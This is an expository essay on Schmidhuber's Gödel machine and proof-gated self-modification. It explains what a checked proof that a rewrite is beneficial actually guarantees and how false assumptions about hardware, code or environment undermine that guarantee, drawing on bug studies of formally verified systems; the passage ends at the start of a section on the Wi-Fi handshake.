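# What a Proof That a Self-Modification Is Beneficial Actually Guarantees

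## Programs that rewrite themselves only after a proof

A self-improving program changes its own code to do its task better. A change may also make the program worse, so the design needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Proof-gated self-modification allows a program to rewrite itself only after a checked proof that the rewrite is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine can replace any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved the replacement useful.

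Such a proof shows that the improvement follows from certain assumptions. Whether the actual machine then does better depends on whether those assumptions are true of it and its surroundings, which the proof itself cannot show.

### Proofs and proof checkers

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and inference rules, which are patterns for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A theorem is any statement that has a proof.

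Suppose that a program's axioms include the first two lines below. "Utility" stands for a number that measures how well the program does.

1. The new search routine takes half as many steps as the old one.
2. If the new search routine takes half as many steps as the old one, then switching to it raises utility.
3. Switching to the new search routine raises utility.

Line 3 follows by modus ponens, the rule that lets us derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The three lines together are a complete proof.

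A proof checker is a program that decides whether a proof is valid. It looks up lines 1 and 2 in the list of axioms and compares the symbols in line 3 with the pattern of the rule. None of this requires knowing what a search routine is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* treats it as a defining feature of formal systems that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether something is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. Checking a proof is therefore routine even when finding it was very hard. But the checker can't test whether line 1 is true either. If the engineer who wrote that axiom measured badly, and the new routine in fact takes twice as many steps, the checker still accepts the same three lines.

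For serious work, people write proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A small trusted core, the kernel, makes the final check that a proof is valid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel should be a few thousand lines of code. He argues that with a small kernel, everything outside it can be completely unreliable, including an AI system that wrote the proof, because the kernel will reject any invalid step.

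### Consistent is weaker than sound

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement A and its negation, "not A". If it proves such a contradiction, it can prove any statement B, because A implies "A or B", and "A or B" together with "not A" implies B. It can therefore prove "this rewrite raises utility" for any rewrite. Users of proof assistants call an accepted proof of a contradiction a proof of False.

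A system is sound if all its theorems are true of what they describe. Soundness implies consistency, because "A" and "not A" cannot both be true. The converse is false, and the standard counterexample comes from arithmetic.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel found a way to code proofs as numbers, so that "PA is inconsistent" becomes a statement of arithmetic, namely that some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. His second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose we add "PA is inconsistent" to PA as a new axiom. If the enlarged system led to a contradiction, PA alone could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged system is consistent too, even though its new axiom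 is false.

For example, suppose a program goes through all the proofs of PA one at a time and stops if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. The enlarged system proves that this program stops, but the program actually runs forever. The system also correctly proves, for each particular number, that it does not code such a proof. Its only false claim here is that some unidentified number does, so no contradiction ever arises.

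A gate on self-modification relies on proofs about what programs will do, but a consistent system can still prove false theorems about what a program will do. Schmidhuber's central theorem explicitly assumes consistency. This rules out a system that proves everything, but it does not guarantee that the axioms describe the machine and the world correctly.

### What "formally verified" means for software

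Software engineers were using proofs in this way long before anyone proposed letting a program act on proofs about itself. They call a program formally verified when a machine-checked proof shows that it meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do and what it may assume about its surroundings.

De Moura reports that Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's AI model Claude convert the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that the result meets a one-line specification. For any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data must give back the original. The proof covers all these inputs, which no amount of testing could do. But the specification doesn't limit the size of the compressed data, so a compressor and a decompressor that both copied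 their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore has to check the specification for missing requirements.

A proof about a program always relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the running system but that nobody has proved correct. The fullest public account of one comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. The seL4 project has proved that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification requires, and for some configurations it has extended the proof to the binary code that the processor executes. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works as the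 formal model predicts. The project leaves the consistency of the underlying logic and the prover's correct checking of this proof off the list because they are assumptions of a different kind.

The project presents the list of assumptions as a strength, with some reason, because someone who wants to trust the kernel can concentrate on a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The record so far supports this, since the team reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009, while small defects have turned up in the unverified parts. The project also says that no proof can remove the lowest-level assumptions, which concern the physical world, and that people have to validate them by other means.

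### The loop of the Gödel machine

In the Gödel machine, the program that the proof is about and the program that produces the proof sit on the same computer. One part of the initial software is an ordinary problem solver, which receives inputs from the environment and acts on it. Another part is a proof searcher. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software itself, the environment, and the utility function, which is the formal measure of success that the proof is meant to show will rise. (There is nothing circular about software that contains its own description, since a program can include instructions for printing out its own text.)

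The machine then works in a loop of proposing a rewrite, trying to prove it beneficial, checking the proof and switching to the new code. The searcher proposes a rewrite as code that would carry it out. For that rewrite, it tries to prove the target theorem, which formally states that switching to the new code now has higher utility than continuing with the old code. To find a proof, it runs many short programs, each of which builds a proof line by line. These programs can add lines only through certain instructions. One appends an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to two earlier lines. If the rule does not fit, the machine breaks off the attempt. Schmidhuber concludes that an incorrect line can never get in, and that checking therefore only requires seeing whether the last line is a target theorem.

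If the machine proves that a rewrite is beneficial, it checks that there is still time to act, because the theorem refers to a particular moment, and then passes control to the new code. The new code may overwrite almost everything, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's example of an easy case resembles the three-line proof above. It may be simple to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the short time the change takes, without calculating the utility of either option. The machine will pass over many other good changes because it cannot prove that they are beneficial.

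The self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 accept changes based on tests instead of proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement as impractical and tested each rewritten coding agent on benchmarks. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes later systems that also rely on observed results. Even in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), where Lean checks every proof the agent produces, the agent's changes to itself are evaluated on a benchmark.

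### Cheaper proofs

For most of the field's history, the labor of writing proofs was enough to keep proof-gated self-modification theoretical. According to Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel needed around 165,000 lines of proof. When the team later added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. The time needed for updates matters more for a program that rewrites itself, because every rewrite needs a new proof. Formal proofs in pure mathematics were no less laborious. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years according to Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

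AI systems have changed this very quickly. Donaldson dates the step change to the models of late 2025. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which Anthropic published on 4 September. The theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2, went unproved for more than 350 years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the formal proof is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library, which it builds on. According to the technical companion, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems, and the only Lean that humans wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal.

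No referee will read 13 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on Lean, two independent external checkers, the three standard Lean axioms that the proof uses, and a comparison which confirmed that the one-line statement matches Mathlib's. For Fermat's Last Theorem, these are very good grounds for confidence. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, described it as proved "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

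A target theorem can never be in that position, because it is about a particular computer running particular code in surroundings that somebody had to describe in axioms. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that generative AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust. Faster proof search also does not remove the need for assumptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a coding agent gains from an extra tool depends heavily on the task and on how its underlying model was trained, so nobody can prove the change beneficial without restrictive assumptions. A designer whose prover is fast but cannot prove the theorem may well be tempted to add the missing assumption as an axiom. The proof would then pass the checker, but whether it could be trusted would depend on whether the axiom was true.

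A proof that a self-modification is beneficial holds of the running machine on five conditions:

1. The world model is true. These are the axioms about how the environment may respond to the system's actions.
2. The utility function in the proof measures what its designers wanted.
3. The program that the axioms describe is the program that actually runs.
4. The hardware behaves as the axioms describe, although, as Schmidhuber himself remarks, all physical hardware is prone to error.
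5. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The seL4 project considers a failure here much less likely than a fault in its assumptions about hardware and unverified code.

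## What the theorem of improvement states

The five conditions follow from the way Schmidhuber sets up the proof. In version 5 of *Gödel Machines*, from December 2006, the machine has a single life of cycles numbered from 1 to T, and its designers may or may not know T in advance. The machine's state at cycle t, written s(t), is a string of 0s and 1s containing everything in its storage. Within this string, *time* holds the number of the current cycle, x the inputs, y the outputs and p the software. Everything outside the machine is the environment, whose state at cycle t is Env(t).

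In each cycle the hardware carries out one elementary operation, and a fixed function F determines the result:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

The environment changes too, possibly at random and possibly in response to the machine's outputs. The software is part of the state, so rewriting it just changes some of the bits in s.

### Utility as expected reward

In each cycle τ the machine receives a reward r(τ), which is a number. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

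u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

E_μ is the expected value, the average of the possible totals weighted by their probabilities under a distribution μ. The bar means "given that the machine is in state s and the environment is in state Env". Designers can choose a different formal measure, such as reward in the worst case or reward per unit of time.

The designers will rarely know μ, so the axioms may specify only that it belongs to some set M of candidates. Unless the axioms also give the probability of each candidate, a proof about expected reward has to hold for every member of M. Suppose M has two members, and the old program earns 1 per cycle under both. A new program would earn 1.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second. No valid proof can show that the new program is better, because the axioms allow the second candidate, under which it is worse. If the designers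 remove that candidate from M, such a proof becomes possible. A smaller M therefore makes more rewrites provable, but it also makes the real distribution more likely to lie outside M.

### Six groups of axioms

The axiom system, which Schmidhuber calls A, has six groups of axioms.

| Group | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the state changes from one cycle to the next | The number that points to the next instruction goes up by 1 if it still fits in 64 bits and no jump is due |
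| Reward | The rewards that certain inputs bring, and the costs of instructions and outputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 read 11 |
| Environment | How new inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and the handling of strings | The standard axioms of probability |
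| Initial state | The contents of storage at cycle 1, including the initial software | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | The function u | The formula for expected total reward |

Four of the five conditions correspond to groups in this table. The environment axioms are the world model. The reward and utility axioms express the goal. The initial-state axioms specify which program is running, and the hardware axioms describe what the processor does with it. The uncertainty axioms are standard mathematics, and nobody has a practical reason to doubt them. The remaining condition concerns the checker, which applies the axioms and rules.

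Some of the examples depend on further facts. In the reward example, Schmidhuber assumes that only external inputs can change bits 17 and 18. Otherwise, a program might collect points by writing 11 to those bits itself.

How hard it is to prove a rewrite useful depends heavily on what the axioms contain. Schmidhuber illustrates this with AIXI(t,l), Marcus Hutter's very general problem solver, which begins with an extremely long set-up phase that brings no reward. If the environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever, and a few simple axioms describe this, a short proof shows that the machine should break off the set-up phase and start pressing. The proof is short because the designers have already stated in the axioms that pressing the lever is rewarded.

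### How a proof leads to a switch

The short programs that build proofs have six special instructions for this work, and four of them do most of it. With set-switchprog(m, n), a program copies bits m to n of its scratch space into a variable called *switchprog*, which holds the code of the proposed rewrite. The instructions already described for appending an axiom and applying a rule are get-axiom(n), for the n-th axiom, and apply-rule(k, m, n), for the k-th rule and lines m and n. (The other two are delete-theorem, which frees storage, and state2theorem, which turns the observed contents of storage into a line of the proof.)

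The fourth instruction, check(), decides whether the machine rewrites itself:

1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem. Every target theorem names a particular cycle, t₁, at which the switch is to happen.
2. It tests whether enough time remains before t₁. If not, it does nothing further.
3. It changes a single bit of the state, the *switchbit*, from 0 to 1 and waits until the clock has passed t₁.
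4. It hands control to switchprog, which can then overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

No other instruction can set the switchbit or start switchprog.

### The target theorem

For a given cycle t₁, the target theorem is this formula:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ means "with this change made". The left side is the utility of the state at t₁ with the switchbit set to 1, and the right side is the utility of the same state with the switchbit set to 0. The formula means that the machine can expect more reward over the rest of its life if it runs switchprog at t₁ than if it keeps its present software. The new code does not appear in the formula because set-switchprog has already stored it in s.

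On the right side, "carrying on" means running the present software, including the proof searcher, which may later find and install a different rewrite. The right side therefore includes the reward from anything the searcher would find and the resources used in looking for it. If the new code keeps a proof searcher, the left side includes its later discoveries in the same way.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cycles remain at t₁ and the old code earns 1 per cycle. Installing the rewrite takes 50 cycles, during which the machine earns nothing, and the new code then earns 1.1 per cycle.

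- Continuing yields 1,000 × 1 = 1,000.
- Switching yields 950 × 1.1 = 1,045.

These totals assume that further search would find nothing better. Suppose instead that after 100 cycles the old searcher would find another rewrite, which also takes 50 cycles to install but then earns 1.5 per cycle. Continuing would then yield 100 + 850 × 1.5 = 1,375 rather than 1,000. If the first rewrite deletes the searcher, so that the new code never finds the second one, switching still yields 1,045 and the target theorem is false.

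A proof that the first rewrite is worthwhile must therefore show that the old searcher's future discoveries would add less than 45. This is hard to prove about a program that tries out proof after proof. It is easier if the rewrite leaves the searcher unchanged, because later discoveries then add about the same benefit whether or not the rewrite is made. Schmidhuber expects that limited rewrites will generally be easier to prove useful. He imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm when the shops close at 8:30. It may be able to prove that it should set off at once, before choosing a route.

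The example also shows why the theorem has to name a cycle. The rewrite loses 50 cycles of earnings whenever it happens, but its benefit depends on how many cycles remain. With 550 cycles left, switching and continuing both yield 550. With 500 left, switching yields 495 and continuing yields 500. If a proof arrives after the cycle its theorem names, check() will not act on it.

### Theorem 4.1 and its proof

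Schmidhuber calls his main result the Global Optimality Theorem (Theorem 4.1). It applies to any utility function with a formal definition and assumes that the formal system A is consistent. Under these conditions, if the machine carries out a rewrite after proving a target theorem, starting the new code has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

The proof is only a few lines long. At t₁ the machine either runs the current switchprog or keeps searching. Continuing the search includes every rewrite the searcher could later produce, possibly infinitely many. Schmidhuber argues that if the current rewrite were not the best choice, the searcher could not have proved that running it brings more expected reward than discarding it, assuming that A is consistent. He concludes that the machine does not get stuck in a local optimum by accepting the first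 small improvement it finds, because the target theorem already accounts for the alternatives. He also holds that the same proof covers all later self-changes that this one prepares the way for.

"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result. Schmidhuber describes the rewrite as best "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy". The machine has not found the best possible program, or even the best one that A could prove to be an improvement. There may be a program that earns 3 per cycle, but if the old searcher would not reach it in the remaining 1,000 cycles, it adds nothing to the value of waiting.

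Waiting may also turn out better even when the theorem is true. Suppose the old searcher has a 1 in 10 chance, depending on an input that has yet to arrive, of finding a rewrite that would bring its total to 1,300. Otherwise it will end with 1,000. The expected value of waiting is 0.1 × 1,300 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,030. Switching is the better choice, at 1,045, but one time in ten the machine would have done better to wait.

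### From provable to true

The proof of Theorem 4.1 has a gap. It assumes that every target theorem the searcher proves is true. This is an assumption of soundness, which consistency does not guarantee. Consistency would be enough if A proved the negation of every false target theorem, since a proof of a false one would then produce a contradiction, but a consistent system need not prove all of these negations.

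Suppose a wrong measurement gives A the axiom that the new code earns 1.1 per cycle, when it actually earns 0.9. The machine derives that switching will bring 1,045, compared with 1,000 for keeping the old code. It switches and ends up with 855, which is 145 less than it would have had without the rewrite. If no other axiom concerns what the new code earns, A is still consistent and the proof contains no mistake.

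Consistency does rule out some errors. A system that contains ordinary arithmetic can write out any finite calculation as a proof, so it would contradict itself if it also proved a wrong answer. A consistent A therefore cannot be wrong about 950 × 1.1. If a machine has a finite life and its axioms fully specify its code, its hardware and a predictable environment, the whole comparison becomes a finite calculation. Consistency then ensures that the machine reaches the right answer for the code, hardware and environment that the axioms specify, but it doesn't ensure that the axioms match the real ones.

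With an unlimited lifetime, even the mathematical part of the argument can fail. Suppose A contains the earlier example of a consistent system with false theorems, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system proves that a program looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually stop. The old code will earn one more reward of 1 and then nothing. The new code runs this search and earns a reward of 2 when the search stops. The machine can therefore prove that switching is better. After the switch, it searches forever and earns nothing. No designer would choose such an axiom, but Theorem 4.1 as stated allows any consistent A, so this is a counterexample.

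On a more charitable reading, "utility" means utility in any world that fits the axioms, and a valid proof shows that the rewrite is better in every such world. The heading of Schmidhuber's subsection, which speaks of optimal self-changes "given" u and A, supports this reading. Consistency then ensures that the theorem applies to at least one such world, because by Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorems), any consistent set of axioms in standard first-order logic has at least one interpretation in which all of them hold. The theorem applies to the actual machine only if the machine and its surroundings fit the axioms.

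Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) repeat the original step in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They construct a self-modifying program, show that it makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, and carry Theorem 4.1 over to it. They write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison". Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use the stronger assumption of soundness. They describe the Gödel machine as a gate that accepts a rewrite only with a certificate from a fixed sound proof system. The argument then works, because any target theorem the machine proves is true.

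### What a true target theorem leaves out

Even when every axiom is true, the target theorem concerns only expected reward, which may be very different from the reward the machine actually gets. Suppose that, after installation, the new code has a one-half probability of earning 2.2 per cycle for the rest of its life, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected total is still 1,045, so the target theorem is still true. But half of all machines that make this switch end up with 0, when they could have had 1,000. Schmidhuber mentions a harmless version of this, in which an experiment is worth running even though the result may show that the old behaviour was right all along. Designers who want to exclude large losses have to build that requirement into u. If u measured worst-case reward, the target theorem for this rewrite would compare 0 with 1,000 and would be false.

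The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum gain. An expected total of 1,000.001 satisfies the inequality just as 1,045 does, and the machine switches as soon as it has the proof. A margin that small leaves almost no room for error in the axioms. The designers could require a larger margin, for example by adding 10 to the right side of the inequality, but this would exclude some useful rewrites.

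Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with "≥" in place of ">". A machine that uses it rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The optimality theorem then guarantees only that starting the new code is at least as good as waiting. Such a machine can rewrite itself many times, each time with a valid proof, without gaining anything, so calling these rewrites "improvements" would be misleading.

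The theorem does not cover the useful changes that the machine rejects because it has no proof. Moser and colleagues show that some of these losses are unavoidable. They score a program 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise 0. For any old program that scores 0 and any automatic gate that always reaches a decision, they construct a new program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the new program, it scores 0 and is no better than the old one, but if the gate rejects it, it scores 1 and would have been an improvement. A gate that never accepts a program that is no better than the old one must therefore sometimes reject one that is. Moser and colleagues have formalised this theorem in Lean.

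An unlimited search for proofs still has this problem, because it may never reach a decision. For the same scores, Moser and colleagues conclude that any gate relying on a fixed sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list all the provable improvements by going through every proof in turn, but no program can list all the real ones. A rewrite is an improvement only if the old program scores 0, which it may do by running forever, and no general method can confirm that in every case. Some real improvements must therefore be unprovable in the system. There must be infinitely many of these, since otherwise a program could list every real improvement by adding the missing ones to the provable ones.

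Schmidhuber argues that such limits, which concern all possible programs and inputs, matter little to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its life. This is reasonable, but the machine still needs to find its proofs in time. In the example, the proof is useful only if it arrives while more than 550 cycles remain. He also says that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. That is less convincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes on the evidence of tests, usually with good results. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof for each update with a statistical certificate of improvement. They acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker and describe a trade-off between accepting bad changes and missing good ones.

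### The guarantee as a conditional

With soundness in place of consistency, the guarantee takes the following form. Suppose that the checker has accepted a proof of the target theorem for cycle t₁ and that the machine switches on time. If

1. the world model is true, so that the environment responds only in the ways it allows and the real distribution μ belongs to M,
2. the reward and utility axioms measure what the designers wanted,
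3. the program that the axioms describe is the program that runs,
4. the hardware changes the state exactly as the hardware axioms say, and
5. the checker accepts only valid proofs,

then switching at t₁ gives a better expected result, by the designers' own standard, than continuing with the old code.

If the checker is reliable, the proof it accepts is valid. If the world model and the descriptions of the program and hardware are also correct, then, given ordinary mathematics, the theorem is true and switching does have the higher value of u. If u measures what the designers wanted, switching is also better for them.

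If a premise is false, the conditional doesn't settle whether the rewrite is beneficial, and the same proof can lead to a gain or a loss. Suppose the axiom gives the new code's earnings as 1.1 per cycle. If the code really earns 1.08, switching yields 1,026 and the machine is still better off. If it earns 1.05, the machine ends with 997.5, slightly less than if it had left itself alone.

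## When the assumptions about the environment are false

The world model has to cover the inputs a program will receive next year, which designers can't inspect in advance the way they can inspect its code or time it on test inputs. If the model is wrong, a proof's conclusion can be false even when the axioms describe the program perfectly.

### A false "all"

Suppose again that 1,000 cycles remain, that the old code earns 1 per cycle, and that installing the rewrite takes 50 cycles without earnings. This time the new code does better than the old on inputs of one kind, K, and worse on everything else. The axioms include these three lines:

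1. The old code earns 1 per cycle on every input.
2. The new code earns 1.1 per cycle on inputs of kind K and 0.9 on all others.
3. All inputs are of kind K.

From lines 2 and 3 it follows that the new code will earn 1.1 in each of its 950 cycles. Switching yields 1,045 and continuing yields 1,000, so the machine has its target theorem. Lines 1 and 2 are true, and every step is valid. But if only a share q of the inputs are of kind K, switching really yields

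950 × (1.1q + 0.9(1 − q)) = 950 × (0.9 + 0.2q)

This is more than 1,000 only if q is above about 76%.

| Share of inputs of kind K | Total after switching | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,045 | +45 |
| 90% | 1,026 | +26 |
| 80% | 1,007 | +7 |
| 75% | 997.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 950 | −50 |
| 0% | 855 | −145 |

If 90% of inputs are of kind K, line 3 is false but the switch is still beneficial, because it only needs more than 76%. The proof doesn't include that threshold. A designer who had to write "more than 76% of inputs are of kind K" would know what to measure and how precisely. When the axiom says "all", a single exception refutes it without showing whether the switch is still beneficial. The threshold also rises as the machine's remaining life shortens, from about 53% with 10,000 cycles left to about 95% with 600.

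In a Gödel machine, an exception can also lead to a contradiction. The machine can use state2theorem to add observations to a proof, and Schmidhuber intends this to include information from the environment. Suppose the machine has the axiom "all inputs are of kind K" and records an input of another kind. The proof can then contain both the axiom and "this input is not of kind K". Before the exception, the false axiom made some bad rewrites provable. The contradiction makes the target theorem provable for every rewrite, however bad. Theorem 4.1 no longer applies, because it assumes consistency.

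### Probabilities in the axioms

Schmidhuber says that exact proofs do make sense in an uncertain world. Given the uncertainty axioms, the set M of possible distributions, and expected reward as the utility, the machine can prove statements about expectations, much as machine learning researchers already prove theorems about methods for random environments. He gives a sample theorem that holds whatever the true distribution in M. If certain bits of storage and input have given values, then at some cycle within the next 15,597 a particular input pattern will appear with a probability above 0.998.

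Probabilistic axioms don't have to include the word "all", so a machine with the right distribution would compare 950 × (0.9 + 0.2q) with 1,000 and reject the rewrite when q is too low. Surprises are also less likely to produce contradictions because, as Schmidhuber points out, a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without contradicting the observation.

The probabilities are still axioms, though. Suppose M contains the infinitely many distributions in which each input independently has a fixed probability of at least 0.8 of being of kind K. Switching has an expected total of at least 1,007 under every member of M, so the target theorem is provable. If the real probability is 0.6, the proof doesn't cover the real distribution, which lies outside M, and the expected total is 969, a loss of 31.

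The machine may not notice that its assumption is false. Suppose that 40 of the next 100 inputs are of other kinds. Under any distribution in M, the chance of so many exceptions is below one in 100,000, and a statistician would reject M. But the exceptions don't contradict the axioms, and every proof the machine builds still assumes that the real distribution is in M. Unless the designers have provided some way to reject M, the machine will treat the evidence as an extremely unlikely coincidence.

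Enlarging M is the obvious remedy, but it can also block beneficial rewrites. Schmidhuber mentions the possibility of including every computable distribution, which would cover any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. M would then include an environment that stops all rewards as soon as the machine's outputs differ from those of the old code. Any rewrite that changes the machine's behaviour would lose future rewards in that environment, so no proof that must hold for every member of M could show that the rewrite is beneficial.

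Designers can get around this by weighting the candidates. One of Schmidhuber's examples is the Speed Prior, which gives a low probability to environments that are hard to compute. The proof then only has to show that the rewrite is better on average, so it guarantees a benefit only on average over the designers' own beliefs. For instance, if the axioms give a probability of 0.9 to q = 0.9 and 0.1 to q = 0.6, the expected total is 0.9 × 1,026 + 0.1 × 969 = 1,020.3, and the machine switches. If q is in fact 0.6, it loses the same 31 as before, even though the designers had considered that possibility.

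The machine could try to measure q instead. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 inputs it has seen were of kind K. If the inputs are independent and q never changes, a standard 95% interval for q runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%, all of which is above the threshold. This is good evidence, but it relies on future inputs resembling past ones. That assumption is especially doubtful for a self-modification, because the new code may act differently and the environment may respond. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

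The proofs for some rewrites hardly depend on the world model. If the new code gives the same outputs as the old for every possible input and takes half as many steps, it doesn't matter much which inputs arrive. The proof then relies mainly on the axioms about the program and the hardware, which designers can check far more thoroughly. Rewrites that change how the machine treats its surroundings, including many of the most valuable ones, can be proved beneficial and still turn out not to be if the world model is wrong.

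### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence of how such assumptions fail in practice comes from formally verified software. Distributed systems, which run on several computers connected by a network, are a hard test because networks lose packets and computers crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems whose developers had proved them correct with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, subjecting the running programs to network and disk faults, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

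| System | What it does | Bugs in shim layer | Bugs in specification | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Keeps servers in agreement on the order of commands, using the Multi-Paxos protocol | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | Does the same job with the Raft protocol | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Stores data on several servers while respecting cause and effect | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The shim layer is unverified code that connects verified code to the operating system, disk and network. None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, although the team searched for protocol bugs specifically and spent more than eight months on the work.

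A bug in Chapar is a particularly clear case of a false assumption about the environment. Chapar promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Each server keeps a copy of the data and sends its changes to the others. A change comes with a list of the earlier changes it depends on, and the receiving server waits until it has applied those. The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's servers used UDP, a simple internet protocol that may lose, reorder or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues built this test, with the clients A, B and C on different servers:

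1. A sets "key" to "NA" and then to "Request". C's server applies both changes, so its copy reads "Request".
2. B reads "Request" and, in response, sets "key-effect" to "Reply". C's server applies this too.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first packet to C's server. All the changes it depends on are already in place, so the server applies it again and "key" goes back to "NA".
4. C reads "key-effect" and gets "Reply". It then reads "key" and gets "NA".

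C can see the reply but not the request that caused it. Chapar's developers answered that the system does guarantee causal consistency if the communication properties in their formal model hold. They were right that the theorem was valid, but UDP did not satisfy its condition. Their suggested repairs included abandoning UDP, which would make the assumption true, and modeling reordering, which would replace the assumption with a weaker one and require a new proof. A self-modifying program that discovers a false axiom about its environment will usually have only the second option, because it can't choose its environment as freely as developers can choose a network protocol.

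The other shim-layer bugs follow the same pattern. Of the 11 in total, five concerned communication, three the disk, and three limits on memory or packet size. Verdi's server crashed when a single system call returned only part of a client's request. When saving its state, Verdi erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those steps lost data. If a temporary error prevented it from opening the snapshot during recovery, it recovered as if there were no snapshot and returned wrong results to clients. Another crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function was logically correct but ran out of stack memory when another server lagged by more than 500,000 requests, and the proof did not cover memory use.

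The remaining five bugs did not make the existing servers misbehave, but could have let faulty programs pass verification. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicates, and the result still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew of the omission and did not regard it as a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. In Chapar, one client program contained a check that was always true. The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program accept any program if the underlying prover crashed.

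Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without such proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each of the four systems had at least one. They warn against comparing the totals, since these systems are much larger than the three research prototypes and have far more users. They offer a good explanation for why the verified systems had no protocol bugs. Verified code can violate a proved property only if it contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides it. The shim layer has no such second check, so one mistake there is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no shim-layer bugs.

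The bugs were also concentrated in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which usually came to a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the proofs depended on. The team therefore built a set of tests, called PK, for these parts alone. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and produces false system errors, as real networks and operating systems may do. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so ordinary testing can check many of the assumptions on which a proof depends. However, the team developed PK from these same bugs, so we can't tell from this result how many new ones it would find.

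### The Wi-Fi handshake

Chapar included an assumption about packets that someone could check against how UDP behaves. But a world model can also leave out a relevant event, and then there may be no false axiom to find.

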